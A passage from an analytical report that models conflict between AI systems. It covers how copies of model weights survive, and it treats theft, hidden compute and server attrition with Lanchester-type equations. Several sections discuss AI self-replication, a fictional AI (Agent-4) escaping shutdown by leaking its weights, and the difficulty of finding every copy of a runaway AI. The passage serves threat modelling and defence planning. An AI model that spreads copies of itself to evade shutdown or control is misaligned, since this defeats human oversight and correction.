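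An owner who has lost the weights might also train a replacement. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how for building AI systems is generally spread across source code, documents and people's heads, rather than stored in a single digital artifact as weights are. An attacker would therefore struggle to destroy all of it. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take OpenAI's whole end-2025 fleet a little over a week, if every chip could share the work equally. The owner would also need the training data and a lot of preparation, and would end up with a different model.

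Dormancy can still put a side at a disadvantage. If prices fall at the average rate that Roodman and Bye measured, opponents could match a model's performance after two years for less than 1% of the original price. A side that gets its hardware back after that long may find its old weights of little use in a fight.

### The chance of losing every copy

Suppose X has n stored copies of its weights, and an attack destroys each one with probability z, independently of the others. The chance that X loses them all is zⁿ. With 20 copies and z = 0.9, that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On average two copies survive, and X needs only one because it can make more from it.

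To have a 90% chance of destroying all 20 copies, the attacker would need about a 99.5% chance of destroying each one. If there were 1,000 copies, its chance of missing each one could be no higher than about 1 in 9,500.

If X makes enough new copies between attacks to bring its stock back up to 20, it has about a 52% chance of surviving five such attacks. Without new copies, its chance would be about 1 in 5,000.

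If copying and destruction both go on continuously, the calculation has to compare their rates. Suppose each copy produces new ones at rate m, and the attacker destroys each copy at rate d. Let f be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The attacker destroys the copy before it reproduces with probability d/(m + d). Otherwise there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, which has probability f². So

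f = d/(m + d) + [m/(m + d)]f²

which rearranges to (f − 1)(mf − d) = 0. The solutions are 1 and d/m. If m is greater than d, the right one is d/m, and if it isn't, the line is certain to die out in the end. For n copies that all have to die out, the probability is therefore (d/m)ⁿ. With 10 copies and d/m = 0.8, that is 11%.

Most of this risk comes early. If X gets from 10 copies to 50, its chance of eventually losing them all drops to about 1 in 70,000. When m and d are equal, X will eventually lose every copy, but this can take a while. If each copy produces one new copy a day on average and is destroyed at the same rate, X has an even chance of going from ten copies to none within two weeks.

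Both formulas are elementary probability, but z, m and d have no measured values for a conflict over AI weights, so these percentages are only illustrations. The second formula assumes that the number of new copies depends on the number of existing ones. That assumption fits a model that spreads by copying itself (growth from running units) better than an owner who makes backups, since the owner can make any number of backups from one surviving copy.

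Min reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that Palisade Research showed in May 2026 that AI models could copy open weights to other computers and start them there, although the test machines were deliberately vulnerable. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* noted that the researchers had told the models to replicate, and expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. This would tend to keep m low for large models.

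### Copies that fail together

The formula zⁿ can make a side look much safer than it is, because copies often share a weakness. Suppose X keeps its 20 copies in four data centres, five in each, and an attack on a data centre has a 90% chance of destroying everything inside. The effective n is then four, so X loses all its copies with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, instead of the 0.9²⁰, or 12%, that would apply to 20 independent copies.

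A shared encryption key can be worse. If an attack destroys each copy with probability 0.5, it would destroy 20 independent copies about once in a million attempts. But if there is also a 5% chance that X loses the only key, X's chance of losing every usable copy is at least 5%, however many more it makes. In general, if c is the probability of a failure that ruins all the copies at once, the total is

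c + (1 − c)zⁿ

and extra copies reduce only the second term.

Copies with a common owner also share a risk of deletion, even if they are on different continents. The owner might decide to delete them all, a court might order it, or one person with enough authority over the storage might do it by mistake.

Some protections against theft make these shared failures more likely. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring. Its highest security level has no backup route for recovering a lost key and strongly prioritizes security over keeping the system available. Protecting availability is outside the scope of RAND's study, which is about theft.

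The two aims conflict because a thief has to reach only one copy, while an attacker who wants to eliminate the side has to reach them all. For illustration, the table uses a 1% chance that a thief gets each copy and a 50% chance that an attack destroys each copy, with all outcomes independent.

| Copies | Chance that a thief gets at least one | Chance that an attack destroys them all |
|---|---|---|
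| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.0001% |

Going from one copy to ten makes elimination about 500 times less likely and theft about ten times more likely. Going from ten to twenty nearly doubles the risk of theft, but only removes a risk of elimination that was already small. With these numbers, an owner worried about both risks would probably stop at around ten copies, and would do better to store them in separate locations with separate keys than to add more.

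### Open and closely held weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. For the same reason, destroying particular copies achieves very little.

The most downloaded open models are the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. By mid-August 2026, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads that year on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's (CCPIT, *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model*, 2026). Alibaba also reports more than 3 billion downloads across all platforms. CCPIT calls this a cumulative total, but Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says all of them came in the past six months.

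Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that download figures measure how often someone retrieves a model's files. They don't measure how many copies survive, because an automated system might fetch the same files every time it starts, and many people delete what they have downloaded.

If one Qwen download in a thousand left a complete copy, and the copies were spread evenly over the family's 460 or so models, each model would have more than 4,000 copies. An attacker with a 99.9% chance of destroying each copy would have only about a 1% chance of destroying every copy of a given model.

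Less popular models may be far easier to eliminate, because people can keep copies of a published model but may not do so. Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models on its platform account for almost half of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each.

Many people who have a copy of the weights can't run the model. CCPIT reports that the largest open models from Chinese laboratories reached 2.78 trillion parameters in 2026. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. The largest American open models stayed below 130 billion parameters in most months, which would fit on two H100s. Most people's computers therefore can't run the biggest models, but a copy stored on one could still be useful to a side that has the hardware but has lost its own files.

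Publication also removes the risk of a common owner, because everyone else's copies would still work if the developer deleted its own. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face tracked, 81% carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which allows companies to modify the models and sell products based on them.

Opponents of a side that relies on open weights can download the same weights, run the model, and look for its weaknesses at leisure. If the side has trained the model further, the improved version is a separate set of weights that may exist in only a few places. Losing those copies would set the side back to the public version without eliminating it.

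Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. How hard it would be to eliminate those models depends on how many backups exist and what the backups have in common.

### Theft and destruction

Stealing weights means copying them, so the owner still has the original. The theft doesn't stop the owner's instances or reduce the owner's ability to restart them. It can make the model harder to eradicate, because someone else now controls a copy in another place.

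A copy that only the thief can use doesn't help the owner. If Y steals X's weights and then destroys all of X's copies, the model survives but X has lost it. Stealing weights is closer to capturing compute than to destroying it, except that Y can benefit without first taking anything away from X.

If Y's own model is weaker and it has spare compute, it can run X's stolen model instead. If Y's model is just as good, the stolen weights may still be useful, because Y can test X's model in private and find out where it fails. If this let Y destroy X's instances twice as fast, the number of instances X has running in the earlier example with ten-minute restarts would fall by less than a tenth. But X can't reverse the damage by recovering the stolen file, because it can't know whether Y kept another copy.

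RAND defines five levels of security against theft, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. A system at level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, one at level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and one at level 5 can probably stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible at the time. The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers.

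In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on RAND's security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that the reviews placed both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that neither its safeguards nor any other leading developer's covered sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers.

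A low rating means that a state could probably steal the weights, but not that it could eliminate the model, because reaching one copy is much easier than reaching them all.

### Finding every copy of a runaway AI

The elimination condition is hardest to meet when nobody knows where the copies are. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an extreme case in which an AI outside human control has spread around the world and threatens humanity. He examines three measures the United States might attempt alone and at short notice: damaging electronics over very large areas, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to compete with the rogue AI or remove it.

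Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. Damaging electronics would do enormous harm to people, and the AI might restore itself from backed-up systems. An internet shutdown would be very hard to carry out fully, and at best it would contain the AI without eradicating it. In the continuous-copying formula, a shutdown lowers m but does not raise d, so existing copies remain until someone finds them. People would also have to coordinate the search without the internet.

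He thinks the specialised tools are somewhat more promising, but they are highly speculative and could themselves escape control. His analysis leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which could work well against an AI running in a few known places. For the global case, he puts more weight on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis.

Responders also need to know whose system they are looking for. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need that emerged was to establish who was behind the attack in order to decide on the international response.

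Even a successful search is difficult to confirm, because a dormant copy does nothing detectable from outside. Suppose investigators think there is a 30% chance that a hidden backup exists, and their search would find an existing backup nine times out of ten. If they find nothing, there is still about a 4% chance that a backup exists. A second, equally thorough search that also found nothing would reduce that to about 0.4%, but only if the two searches don't tend to miss backups for the same reasons.

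## Whether the contest moves from instances to compute

Killing instances can't by itself defeat a side that has kept its weights and restarts quickly enough, but taking away its hardware still can. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, made a related point about emulated human brains. They thought the technology would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time, and more likely to destabilise geopolitics if computing time was easy to steal.

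Bellany's restart equations describe the fight over instances, and the fixed-rate equations can describe a fight over hardware. Together they model both fights. This combined model was derived for this report and has not been published or tested, and its numbers are invented.

### Two fights at different speeds

Instances start and stop within minutes, but servers take weeks or months to replace. So over a few hours, the compute stocks C and D hardly change, and the number of instances on each side settles just below its ceiling. Over months, the number of instances rises and falls with compute, because restarts fill any gap below the ceiling almost at once.

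Now let the instances attack servers. Suppose each Y instance needs k servers' worth of compute (normally a small fraction of one) and destroys w of X's servers per day. Y's D servers run about D/k instances, which together destroy (w/k)D servers a day. Write A for w/k and B for the same ratio on X's side, and let g and h now be the number of servers that X and Y add per day. Then

dC/dt = g − AD

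dD/dt = h − BC

These are the fixed-rate equations with servers as the units. So the square law doesn't disappear when lost instances are easy to replace. It moves to compute, and X wins if

√B(C₀ + gT) > √A(D₀ + hT)

where C₀ and D₀ are the starting stocks and T is now 1/√(AB), the time scale on which the two sides destroy each other's servers.

This can matter even if each instance destroys hardware slowly. If a server has eight chips and each chip runs 20 instances, the server runs 160. At a rate of A = 0.01 a day, a single instance then destroys one server every 16,000 days, or about 44 years.

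### A war between two server fleets

In this example, X starts with 600,000 servers and adds 200 a day. Y starts with 400,000 and adds 500 a day. The table compares a slow war with one in which both sides destroy servers ten times as fast.

| | A = B = 0.001 a day | A = B = 0.01 a day |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| X's stock plus production over T | 800,000 | 620,000 |
| Y's stock plus production over T | 900,000 | 450,000 |
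| Winner | Y, after about 2,330 days | X, after about 90 days |
| Servers the winner has left | 729,000 | 448,000 |

X wins the fast war because faster fighting adds more to its lead. X begins 200,000 servers ahead and loses 300 a day of that lead to Y's higher production. It also gains from the fighting, because the larger side destroys more than it loses. When A and B are equal, this daily gain is the lead multiplied by the rate. In the slow war the gain starts at only 200 servers a day, so the lead shrinks and Y draws level after about three years. In the fast war it starts at 2,000 a day, so the lead grows. The winner changes at a rate of 0.0015 a day, where the initial gain exactly offsets Y's extra production.

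As in the earlier war between armies, the dividing value of T is the time Y would need to catch up without any fighting, here 667 days.

### Instances that need less compute

Because A is w/k, Y can raise it without adding servers by running each instance on less compute. If Y can run the same model on half the compute, each server runs twice as many instances and A doubles.

That is just enough to reverse the fast war. With A at 0.02 and B at 0.01, T falls to about 71 days. X's stock and production come to about 614,000 servers, and Y's to about 435,000. But each Y server now destroys twice as much as an X server, so the square law multiplies Y's total by √2, to about 616,000. Y wins narrowly, although X starts with 50% more servers.

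Capability matters more, relative to the number of copies, when the two sides fight over compute than when they fight over instances. Switching to a smaller, less capable model that uses half the compute per instance helps only if the model is more than half as effective, whereas more than a quarter would be enough in a fight between instances. Twice as many instances still deliver twice as much fire, but they no longer spread the enemy's fire over more targets, because the targets are servers and their number hasn't changed.

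### Stolen servers

This model also seems to support Eckersley and Sandberg's worry about theft. If each side captures servers instead of destroying them, fighting adds to X's lead twice as fast as before.

In the slow war, fighting would add 400 servers a day to X's lead and Y's production would subtract 300, so the lead would grow from the start. X would win after about five years, whereas it loses if both sides only destroy servers. This assumes that X can run its own instances on every server it captures.

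Theft therefore makes an early lead in compute more valuable and a lead in production less valuable.

### Hidden compute

The equations so far assume that each side knows where the other's servers are. If it has to search for them, the right equations are the ones for unaimed fire, which *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) sets beside those for aimed fire. With production added and servers as the units, they become

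dC/dt = g − ACD

dD/dt = h − BCD

where A and B now stand for losses per pair of opposing servers. If they are equal, the fighting again leaves X's lead unchanged, so Y draws level on day 667 however fast or slow the searching is. After that, Y keeps pulling ahead, so production decides the war eventually.

The eventual outcome can take a long time to arrive. If the searching is good enough that each side loses 2,400 servers a day at the start, Y takes almost eleven years to reach a million servers, and X still has about 20,000 then.

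If only Y's servers are hidden, X's stock can grow only while Y has fewer than 200,000 servers, because in the slow war each Y server destroys 0.001 X servers a day. Y adds 500 a day, so to hold Y at 200,000, X has to find and destroy 0.25% of Y's hidden servers every day. X's ability to search falls as it loses its own servers. Deitchman's *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) found that a guerrilla force can beat defenders who are superior overall in both numbers and weapons. The defenders can still win with suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes, but Deitchman thought it would be very hard to reduce the large numerical advantage that successful defenders had needed in recent wars.

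The equations for unaimed fire suit only a side with many small sites, because they assume that finding one target doesn't help to find the next. A search that finds one server in a large data centre has usually found all the others, and the building can't move.

Even a small hidden share of compute could be significant. In the fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), governments agree to shut down most AI hardware and hope to keep undeclared "dark" compute below 5% of the total. Five percent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would be 800,000, nearly half of what OpenAI was using.

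### When the assumptions fail

The argument depends on instances being restarted faster than they are killed. In the earlier example with slow restarts, one side lost all its instances in about 45 hours. In the first 45 hours of the fast server war, X destroys less than 3% of Y's servers. So with slow restarts, the loser would run out of instances while it still owned most of its servers. It would have no instances to defend them or to attack with, so the winner could destroy or capture them without losing any of its own.

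Attacks on instances still have a small effect when restarts are quick. At the rates in the earlier ten-minute example, if X has 600,000 servers and Y has 400,000, X keeps about 95% of its places in use and Y about 88%. The larger side loses a smaller share because it faces fewer opponents for its size. This raises B relative to A by about 8%, which could decide a close war but wouldn't change the winner in either column of the table.

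The model also assumes that compute changes slowly, although a closed cloud account or a strike on a data centre can remove a lot of it at once. Such a loss is fairly easy to include as a one-time subtraction from C or D. In the slow war, Y's total exceeds X's by 100,000, so Y can lose up to 100,000 servers, a quarter of its stock, on the first day and still win. A loss on day 500 is discounted to 61% of its size, just as late reinforcements are, so it would have to exceed about 165,000 servers to change the result.

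If a shock destroys X's last usable stored copy of the weights, B falls to zero as the running instances die, leaving X's servers for Y to capture. The server equations apply only while both sides still have a usable stored copy.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that a side with more compute destroys more of its opponent's compute. The attacks on data centres in 2026 came from Iranian and Ukrainian drones, and the number of drones a country can launch doesn't depend on how many AI chips it owns. If Y's drones destroy a fixed 600 servers a day while X adds 200, X's stock of 600,000 lasts 1,500 days, however many servers Y has. The square law would apply only if the instances themselves did the damage, for example by breaking into control systems, or if they did enough of the planning and production behind the drones that more compute meant more drones.

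If instances can end other instances but can't harm hardware, A and B are both zero. The contest is then only a race to build or buy servers, in which Y passes X on day 667 and neither side ever eliminates the other.

Production is unlikely to stay fixed either. X's 200 servers a day add only 12% to its stock in the first year, while the world's additions of AI compute have been growing 2.5-fold a year. A side might also buy new servers with the income from its existing ones, so that production rises and falls with the stock. If both stocks grow at the same percentage rate, the growth cancels out and the equations reduce to the square law without reinforcement. X then wins the slow war too, after about 805 days. Y's advantage in the slow war therefore depends on a source of new servers that losses at the front don't reduce.

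Finally, A and B have to stay constant. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* attaches this condition to the classical result that the stronger side keeps its advantage throughout a battle. Constancy may be a reasonable assumption over an afternoon, or even over the 90 days of the fast war, but it is hard to believe over the six years of the slow war, given how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling. The slow war is useful for showing the direction of production's effect, but its date for Y's victory is unreliable.

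### Numbers and capability in writing on AI conflict

Writers on conflict involving AI disagree about how much numbers matter, and hardly any of them use attrition equations. Karnofsky puts the most weight on numbers, arguing in a post on Cold Takes that AI systems no more capable than humans could defeat humanity if they came to have greater numbers and resources than people and coordinated against them.

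Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, leave numbers out almost entirely. They ask whether the future will contain one superintelligent AI or several, and they answer with three lengths of time. AT is the time the leading AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack, DT is the time its rival needs to prepare a defence, and LT is how far the rival lags behind. The leader eliminates its rival if

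AT < LT + DT

If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the rival is 15 days behind, the rival is ready on day 18 and survives. In one of their examples, the three times are somewhat uncertain but have these averages, and the leader's chance of success is about 0.3%. If the rival is 60 days behind and an attack takes 6, the leader is almost certain to succeed.

In the model, both AIs take the same time to become capable of attacking, so that time cancels out. Compute, material resources and intelligence enter the model only by lengthening or shortening its three durations. A side with 600,000 servers therefore has no advantage over one with 400,000 unless the extra servers speed up its attack or its defence.

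Their model also defines an attack as permanently disempowering any opponent that hasn't mounted a defence. This leaves out recovery from stored copies, which is what makes AI instances unusual in an attrition model. To permanently disempower an opponent that can restart from stored weights, one operation would have to stop the running instances and either destroy every usable copy of the weights or keep the opponent from ever getting hardware again. That probably makes AT much longer than the time needed to break into a network. A completed defence also protects its owner permanently, so the model cannot represent a long war in which both sides keep losing servers.

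Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume a single decisive encounter, which they consider reasonable if the first clash between two AIs is likely to settle the contest, and they name repeated interactions as an important subject for later work. Whether their model or the server equations are more appropriate depends mostly on whether a first strike can be complete. If it can, the head start determines the outcome, but if enough compute and at least one copy of the weights survive, the stocks and production rates begin to affect it.

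They also suggest a way to bring compute in directly, by making each side's chance of victory depend on how much it spends on the conflict. One of their formulas for the leader's chance is

C₁ᵐ/(C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

where C₁ and C₂ are the amounts that the leader and its rival spend, and m sets how strongly a difference in spending affects the result. With 600,000 servers against 400,000, the leader's chance is 60% if m is 1, 69% if m is 2 and 98% if m is 10. The square law without production is the extreme case, in which the larger of two equally effective sides always wins.

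Their other formula uses the difference between C₁ and C₂ instead of the ratio. Doubling both stocks raises the leader's chance of winning under the difference formula but leaves it unchanged under the ratio formula. Nobody has the data to say which formula is closer to the truth for AI, or what m should be.

They also cite research suggesting that cyberattackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because attacker and defender are unlikely to find the same security hole. With enough investment, the defender finds and closes most of the holes, and the advantage may pass to the defence. The server equations omit this effect, because the term −AD makes X's losses depend only on how much compute Y has. If X's own instances can find and repair weaknesses, A should fall as X puts more compute into defence. A large stock of compute would then be useful for defence as well as attack,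 which would favour whichever side is ahead.

The AI Futures Project's scenario, set mostly in 2027, combines both kinds of strength. An AI called Agent-4, whose goals conflict with its makers' goals, escapes shutdown by leaking its weights onto so many public and underground sites that nobody can remove them all. More than a dozen countries start running it. Agent-4 is better at hacking than Elara-3, the AI that the United States relies on, and it helps its hosts recover quickly from American cyberattacks.

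Leaked weights and better hacking aren't enough, though. The countries that run Agent-4 expect the United States to overtake them because of an "enormous compute asymmetry". To slow the United States down, an Iranian drone swarm strikes an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. This scene was written before real Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres there in March 2026. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they expect their edge to disappear as the United States uses its compute to improve Elara-3, so they settle for a share of the universe.

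The story fits the combined model quite well. Copying the weights everywhere makes Agent-4 nearly impossible to eliminate, but leaves it dependent on whatever compute its hosts have. Agent-4's skill at hacking corresponds to a high destruction rate, and the improvements to Elara-3 would raise the other side's rate. But a scenario is a set of judgments rather than evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape this one, comments that its sequence of upheaval followed by a grand treaty feels a bit too fast and too optimistic.

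The scenario also has Agent-4 and its ally ask for more than their strength would justify, because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. The server equations can't represent this bargaining, but the model in Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* can. Each side compares a peaceful share of some resources with a chance of winning everything the war doesn't destroy. If a side has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of the resources, fighting is worth 40% of the total to it, so it should accept any peaceful share above that.

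Goldstein measures power as the chance of victory, which he expects to rise for AI systems as they gain compute and data. He suggests that a war might be over access to information or control of parts of the internet more than over territory. His main concern is that rapid growth makes deals hard to keep. The side falling behind knows that its rival will be able to demand better terms later, so it has a reason to attack while it can still win.

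He is writing about AI systems and humanity, but the two server fleets face the same problem. At the fast rate of 0.01 a day, X wins if the war starts today. Its lead shrinks by 300 servers with each day of peace, and after 567 days Y would win even a fast war. X therefore has about a year and a half in which an attack would work. Y can't easily reassure X, because Y's advantage would keep growing even if Y promised not to use it.

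## Choosing between forces in action and their sources

If X does attack, it must choose between hitting the units Y has in action and hitting whatever Y would use to replace them. Analysts have studied this choice since at least the 1950s. Berkovitz and Dresher (1959), in *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War*, treated it as a game in which each side divides its aircraft between destroying enemy aircraft, defending against air attack and supporting troops on the ground.

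### Isaacs's war of attrition and attack

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs set out a simpler version in his book *Differential Games* (1965). Two nations, U and V, fight a long war that ends on a known date. They have x₁ and x₂ weapons and produce m₁ and m₂ new ones a day. Each nation uses some of its weapons to deplete the other's stock and sends the rest to the front. If U uses a share u for depletion and V uses a share v, the stocks change at the rates

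dx₁/dt = m₁ − c₁vx₂

dx₂/dt = m₂ − c₂ux₁

Here c₁ is the number of U's weapons that one V weapon destroys per day, and c₂ is the number of V's weapons that one U weapon destroys per day. V's weapons are more effective, so c₁ is larger than c₂. If both sides put everything into depletion, u and v are 1 and the equations reduce to the fixed-rate reinforcement equations.

The winner is the nation that keeps more weapons at the front over the whole war. V's lead is the total, from start to finish, of

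(1 − v)x₂ − (1 − u)x₁

and V tries to make it as large as possible while U tries to make it as small as possible. The natural unit is the weapon-day, meaning one weapon at the front for one day.

Each side does best by putting all its weapons into depletion at first and later switching them all to the front. To see why, suppose the war has s days left and U already has all its weapons at the front. A V weapon that spends a day at the front adds one weapon-day to V's total. If it spends the day on depletion instead, it destroys c₁ of U's weapons, each of which would have spent the remaining s days at the front. Depletion is therefore better as long as c₁s is more than 1, so V should switch to the front 1/c₁ days before the end.

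U's decision is harder, because a V weapon can do two kinds of harm. In the last 1/c₁ it can only add weapon-days at the front. Before that, it destroys U's weapons, which is worth c₁s a day to V. Adding these up, a V weapon with s days left is worth

c₁s²/2 + 1/(2c₁)

weapon-days. U should keep destroying V's weapons as long as c₂ times this value is more than 1, which means turning to the front

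(1/c₁)√(2c₁/c₂ − 1)

before the end. With c₁ = 0.02 and c₂ = 0.01 a day, V turns at 50 days and U at about 87.

| Time left in the war | V's weapons | U's weapons |
|---|---|---|
| More than 87 days | Deplete U's stock | Deplete V's stock |
| 87 to 50 days | Deplete U's stock | Fight at the front |
| Less than 50 days | Fight at the front | Fight at the front |

The side that is worse at depletion gives it up first. Neither switching time depends on how many weapons the nations have or produce, unless one nation runs out of weapons.

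Isaacs reached his solution by informal methods. *On Isaac's War Game of Attrition and Attack Using Dynamic Programming Approach* (Benghebrid, Bouremani and Benterki, 2024) gets the same two switching times and proves that the strategies are optimal in the last two phases. It also covers cases Isaacs left out, in which one nation's stock, traced back from the end of the war, reaches zero before the switching time. It doesn't construct the opening phase, but that phase follows from the same reasoning, because weapons on both sides are worth more when there is more time left to use them.

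An invented example shows what V gains by waiting. With 87 days left, each nation has 1,000 weapons and makes 10 a day. If both send their weapons to the front immediately, each supplies about 124,000 weapon-days and neither gains an advantage. If V spends the first 37 days on depletion instead, its total falls to about 81,000, but U's falls to about 66,000, giving V a lead of 15,000.

The solution requires a known end date, which real wars rarely have. Suppose instead that the war has the same chance of ending each day it continues and that U stays at the front. V should then choose depletion if the expected remaining time is more than 50 days and the front if it is less. Because the expected remaining time stays the same throughout the war, V never switches from one to the other.

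Isaacs also assumes no diminishing returns. The hundredth weapon that V assigns to depletion destroys as many of U's weapons as the first, so dividing the force never gives an advantage. If the easy targets ran out first, dividing it would usually be better.

### When a lost weapon comes back

In Isaacs's game a destroyed weapon is lost for the rest of the war, but an AI instance that restarts in ten minutes is out of action only for that long, however much of the conflict remains. At the earlier rate of one opponent every two hours, an instance that spends an hour attacking other instances deprives the other side of about five minutes of running time and uses up an hour of its own. This is a bad exchange at any stage, unless those five minutes are unusually valuable.

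Servers fit the game better because they take a long time to replace. At the rate in the earlier fast war, the instances on one server need 100 days to destroy one enemy server. The attack is worthwhile only if the enemy then goes without that server for more than 100 days, so both its replacement and the rest of the conflict must take longer than that.

Production is worth attacking even earlier than existing weapons. Isaacs's production rates, m₁ and m₂, are fixed, but Mjelde (1983), in *A War of Area Attrition and Aimed Attack Properties of Optimal Strategies*, considers a war in which attacks on the supply system lower the enemy's rate of weapons supply. Suppose that in Isaacs's game one V weapon could spend a day reducing U's production by 0.0002 weapons a day for the rest of the war. With s days left, U would lose 0.0001s² weapon-days, compared with 0.02s if the V weapon destroyed existing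 weapons instead. V should then attack factories until 200 days before the end, stocks until 50 days before the end, and after that fight at the front.

### Supply units as targets

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units*, consider a different kind of source. Their supply units don't replace losses but make the existing fighters more effective. A Blue force fights one or more Red forces, each with its own supply units. If Red starts with A₀ supply units and has A left, each Red fighter destroys Blue units at the rate

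e₀ + (e − e₀)A/A₀

where e is the fighter's rate with full supply and e₀ its rate with none.

Blue has to decide where to shoot. Nguyen and colleagues give each target a "threatening rate", which is how fast one Blue unit can reduce Red's total firepower by shooting at it. If a Blue unit can destroy f fighters or g supply units per unit of time, the rates are

fe for fighters

g(e − e₀)R₀/A₀ for supply units

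where R₀ is the number of fighters at the start. Their rule is to put all of Blue's fire on the target with the highest rate and recalculate whenever a target is gone. *Optimal fire allocation in a combat model of mixed NCW type* (2021) reaches the same rule for a related model.

In one of their battles, 350 Blue units face two Red forces. The larger has 150 fighters and 40 supply units, and each fighter destroys 0.7 Blue units per unit of time with supply but only 0.3 without. In the same time, one Blue unit can destroy either 0.5 of those fighters, which reduces Red's firepower by 0.35, or 0.4 of their supply units, which reduces it by 0.6. So Blue should start with the larger force's supply units, then destroy the smaller force of 120, and finally the 150 fighters. Solving the equations gives 138 Blue survivors. If Blue ignores supply and attacks the larger force first, only 68 survive.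 If it starts with the smaller force's supply units and then attacks that force, it loses.

The rule isn't always optimal, though. In another of their battles, with 400 Blue units, it leads Blue to destroy both sets of supply units before any fighters, which leaves about 125 survivors. Blue would have about 135 if it first destroyed the 150 fighters, whose supply units would then be harmless, and attacked only the other force's supply. The rule misses this because it looks only at the immediate drop in firepower. (Nguyen and colleagues publish a third order, because they leave one force's threatening rate unchanged after its supply has gone. By their own equations, Blue loses with that order.)

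Supply units make good targets when a few of them support many fighters. A server that runs 160 AI instances is an extreme case, since the instances can do nothing without it. By the threatening rates, an attacker should target servers if it can disable them at more than 1/160 of the rate at which it can end instances. This threshold leaves out replacement, and including it makes servers even better targets.

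### What a stalemate makes possible

Bellany argues that a stalemate creates an opportunity to attack supply. If the balance at the front is stable, a side can withdraw part of its force without much risk and use it against the enemy's transport and economy. In his equations, attacks on transport mainly slow the enemy's replacements, while attacks on the economy lower the enemy's ceiling. Diplomacy can do both, by persuading neighbours to refuse transit or allies to leave.

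He thinks small changes of this kind can have very large consequences because they can make a stable balance unstable. His examples are the Gulf War of 1990–91, where bombing and an arms embargo had all but decided the outcome before the ground battle, and Kosovo in 1999, where the losing side arguably gave in without one.

The earlier example with ten-minute restarts supports the first half of this argument. If X takes a tenth of its instances out of the fight, it frees more than 900 of them, while its running total falls only from 9,231 to 9,224 and Y's rises only to 9,308.

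But small changes to Y's supply would not break that stalemate. To hold Y at zero, X would have to cut Y's places by about 92% or make Y's restarts twelve times slower. With Bellany's estimated ratio of 0.71 for the First World War and equal ceilings, a much smaller cut of 29% in one side's ceiling would be enough for the other to win. Withdrawing troops would also be far more dangerous in that case, though. If one side took a tenth of its force out of the fight, its strength would fall by about 9% and the enemy's would rise by 13%.

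So a side can rarely have both of the advantages that Bellany describes, which are being able to safely spare the effort to attack the enemy's supply and needing to do only a little damage there for a decisive result. AI instances that can be restarted quickly can safely spare the effort, but they need to do a great deal of damage.

Bellany also notes that air attacks on supply are of little use when the enemy's supply lines are very short, as in guerrilla war, and that governments may forbid them for fear of retaliation. The freed effort could also go into developing better weapons.

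### What bombing did to production

The Second World War is the largest test of attacks on the sources of an enemy's strength. Britain and the United States dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in Europe. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a government team of more than a thousand people, followed the Allied armies into Germany to find out what the bombing had achieved.

Germany's arms output tripled under Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942. Output might have grown even more without bombing, so the increase doesn't prove that bombing failed. The Survey therefore studied production in ten bombed cities in detail. It found that output usually recovered within a few weeks of a raid, and that city raids before autumn 1944 had no substantial effect on overall war production.

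One reason was that much of German industry had spare capacity. It worked only one shift a day, so factories could replace wrecked machines with idle ones. Factories also tended to be at the edges of cities, away from the worst damage. The German economy could absorb early losses the way Yandex absorbed the loss of its first data centre.

The attackers also missed a lot. Only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, although American airmen had talked of "pin point" bombing before the war. Attacks on submarine bases achieved little because the bombs couldn't penetrate concrete roofs 12 feet thick.

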